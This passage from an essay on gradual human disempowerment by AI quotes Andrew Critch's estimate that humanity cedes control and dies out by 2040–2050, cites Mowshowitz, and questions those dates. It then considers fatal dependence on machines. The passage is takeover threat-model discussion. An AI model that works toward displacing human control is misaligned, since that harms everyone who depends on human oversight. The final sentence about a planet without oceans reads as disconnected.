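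Estimates of how likely this is are personal judgements. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control and then dies out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He places most of that risk in the 2030s and expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long. Critch's dates seem much too early, however, because machines would first have to become self-sufficient, which Lee doubts will happen within 20 years, and would then have to make life impossible for every farmer and islander within another decade or so.

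Even if machines never harmed anyone, people could become so dependent on them that a later collapse would kill everyone. The same might happen to people living in refuges sealed against mirror bacteria. The species would be safer if some people still farmed outdoors with their own seed and tools. People spared in a shelter on a planet without oceans would live only as long as the machines kept working.
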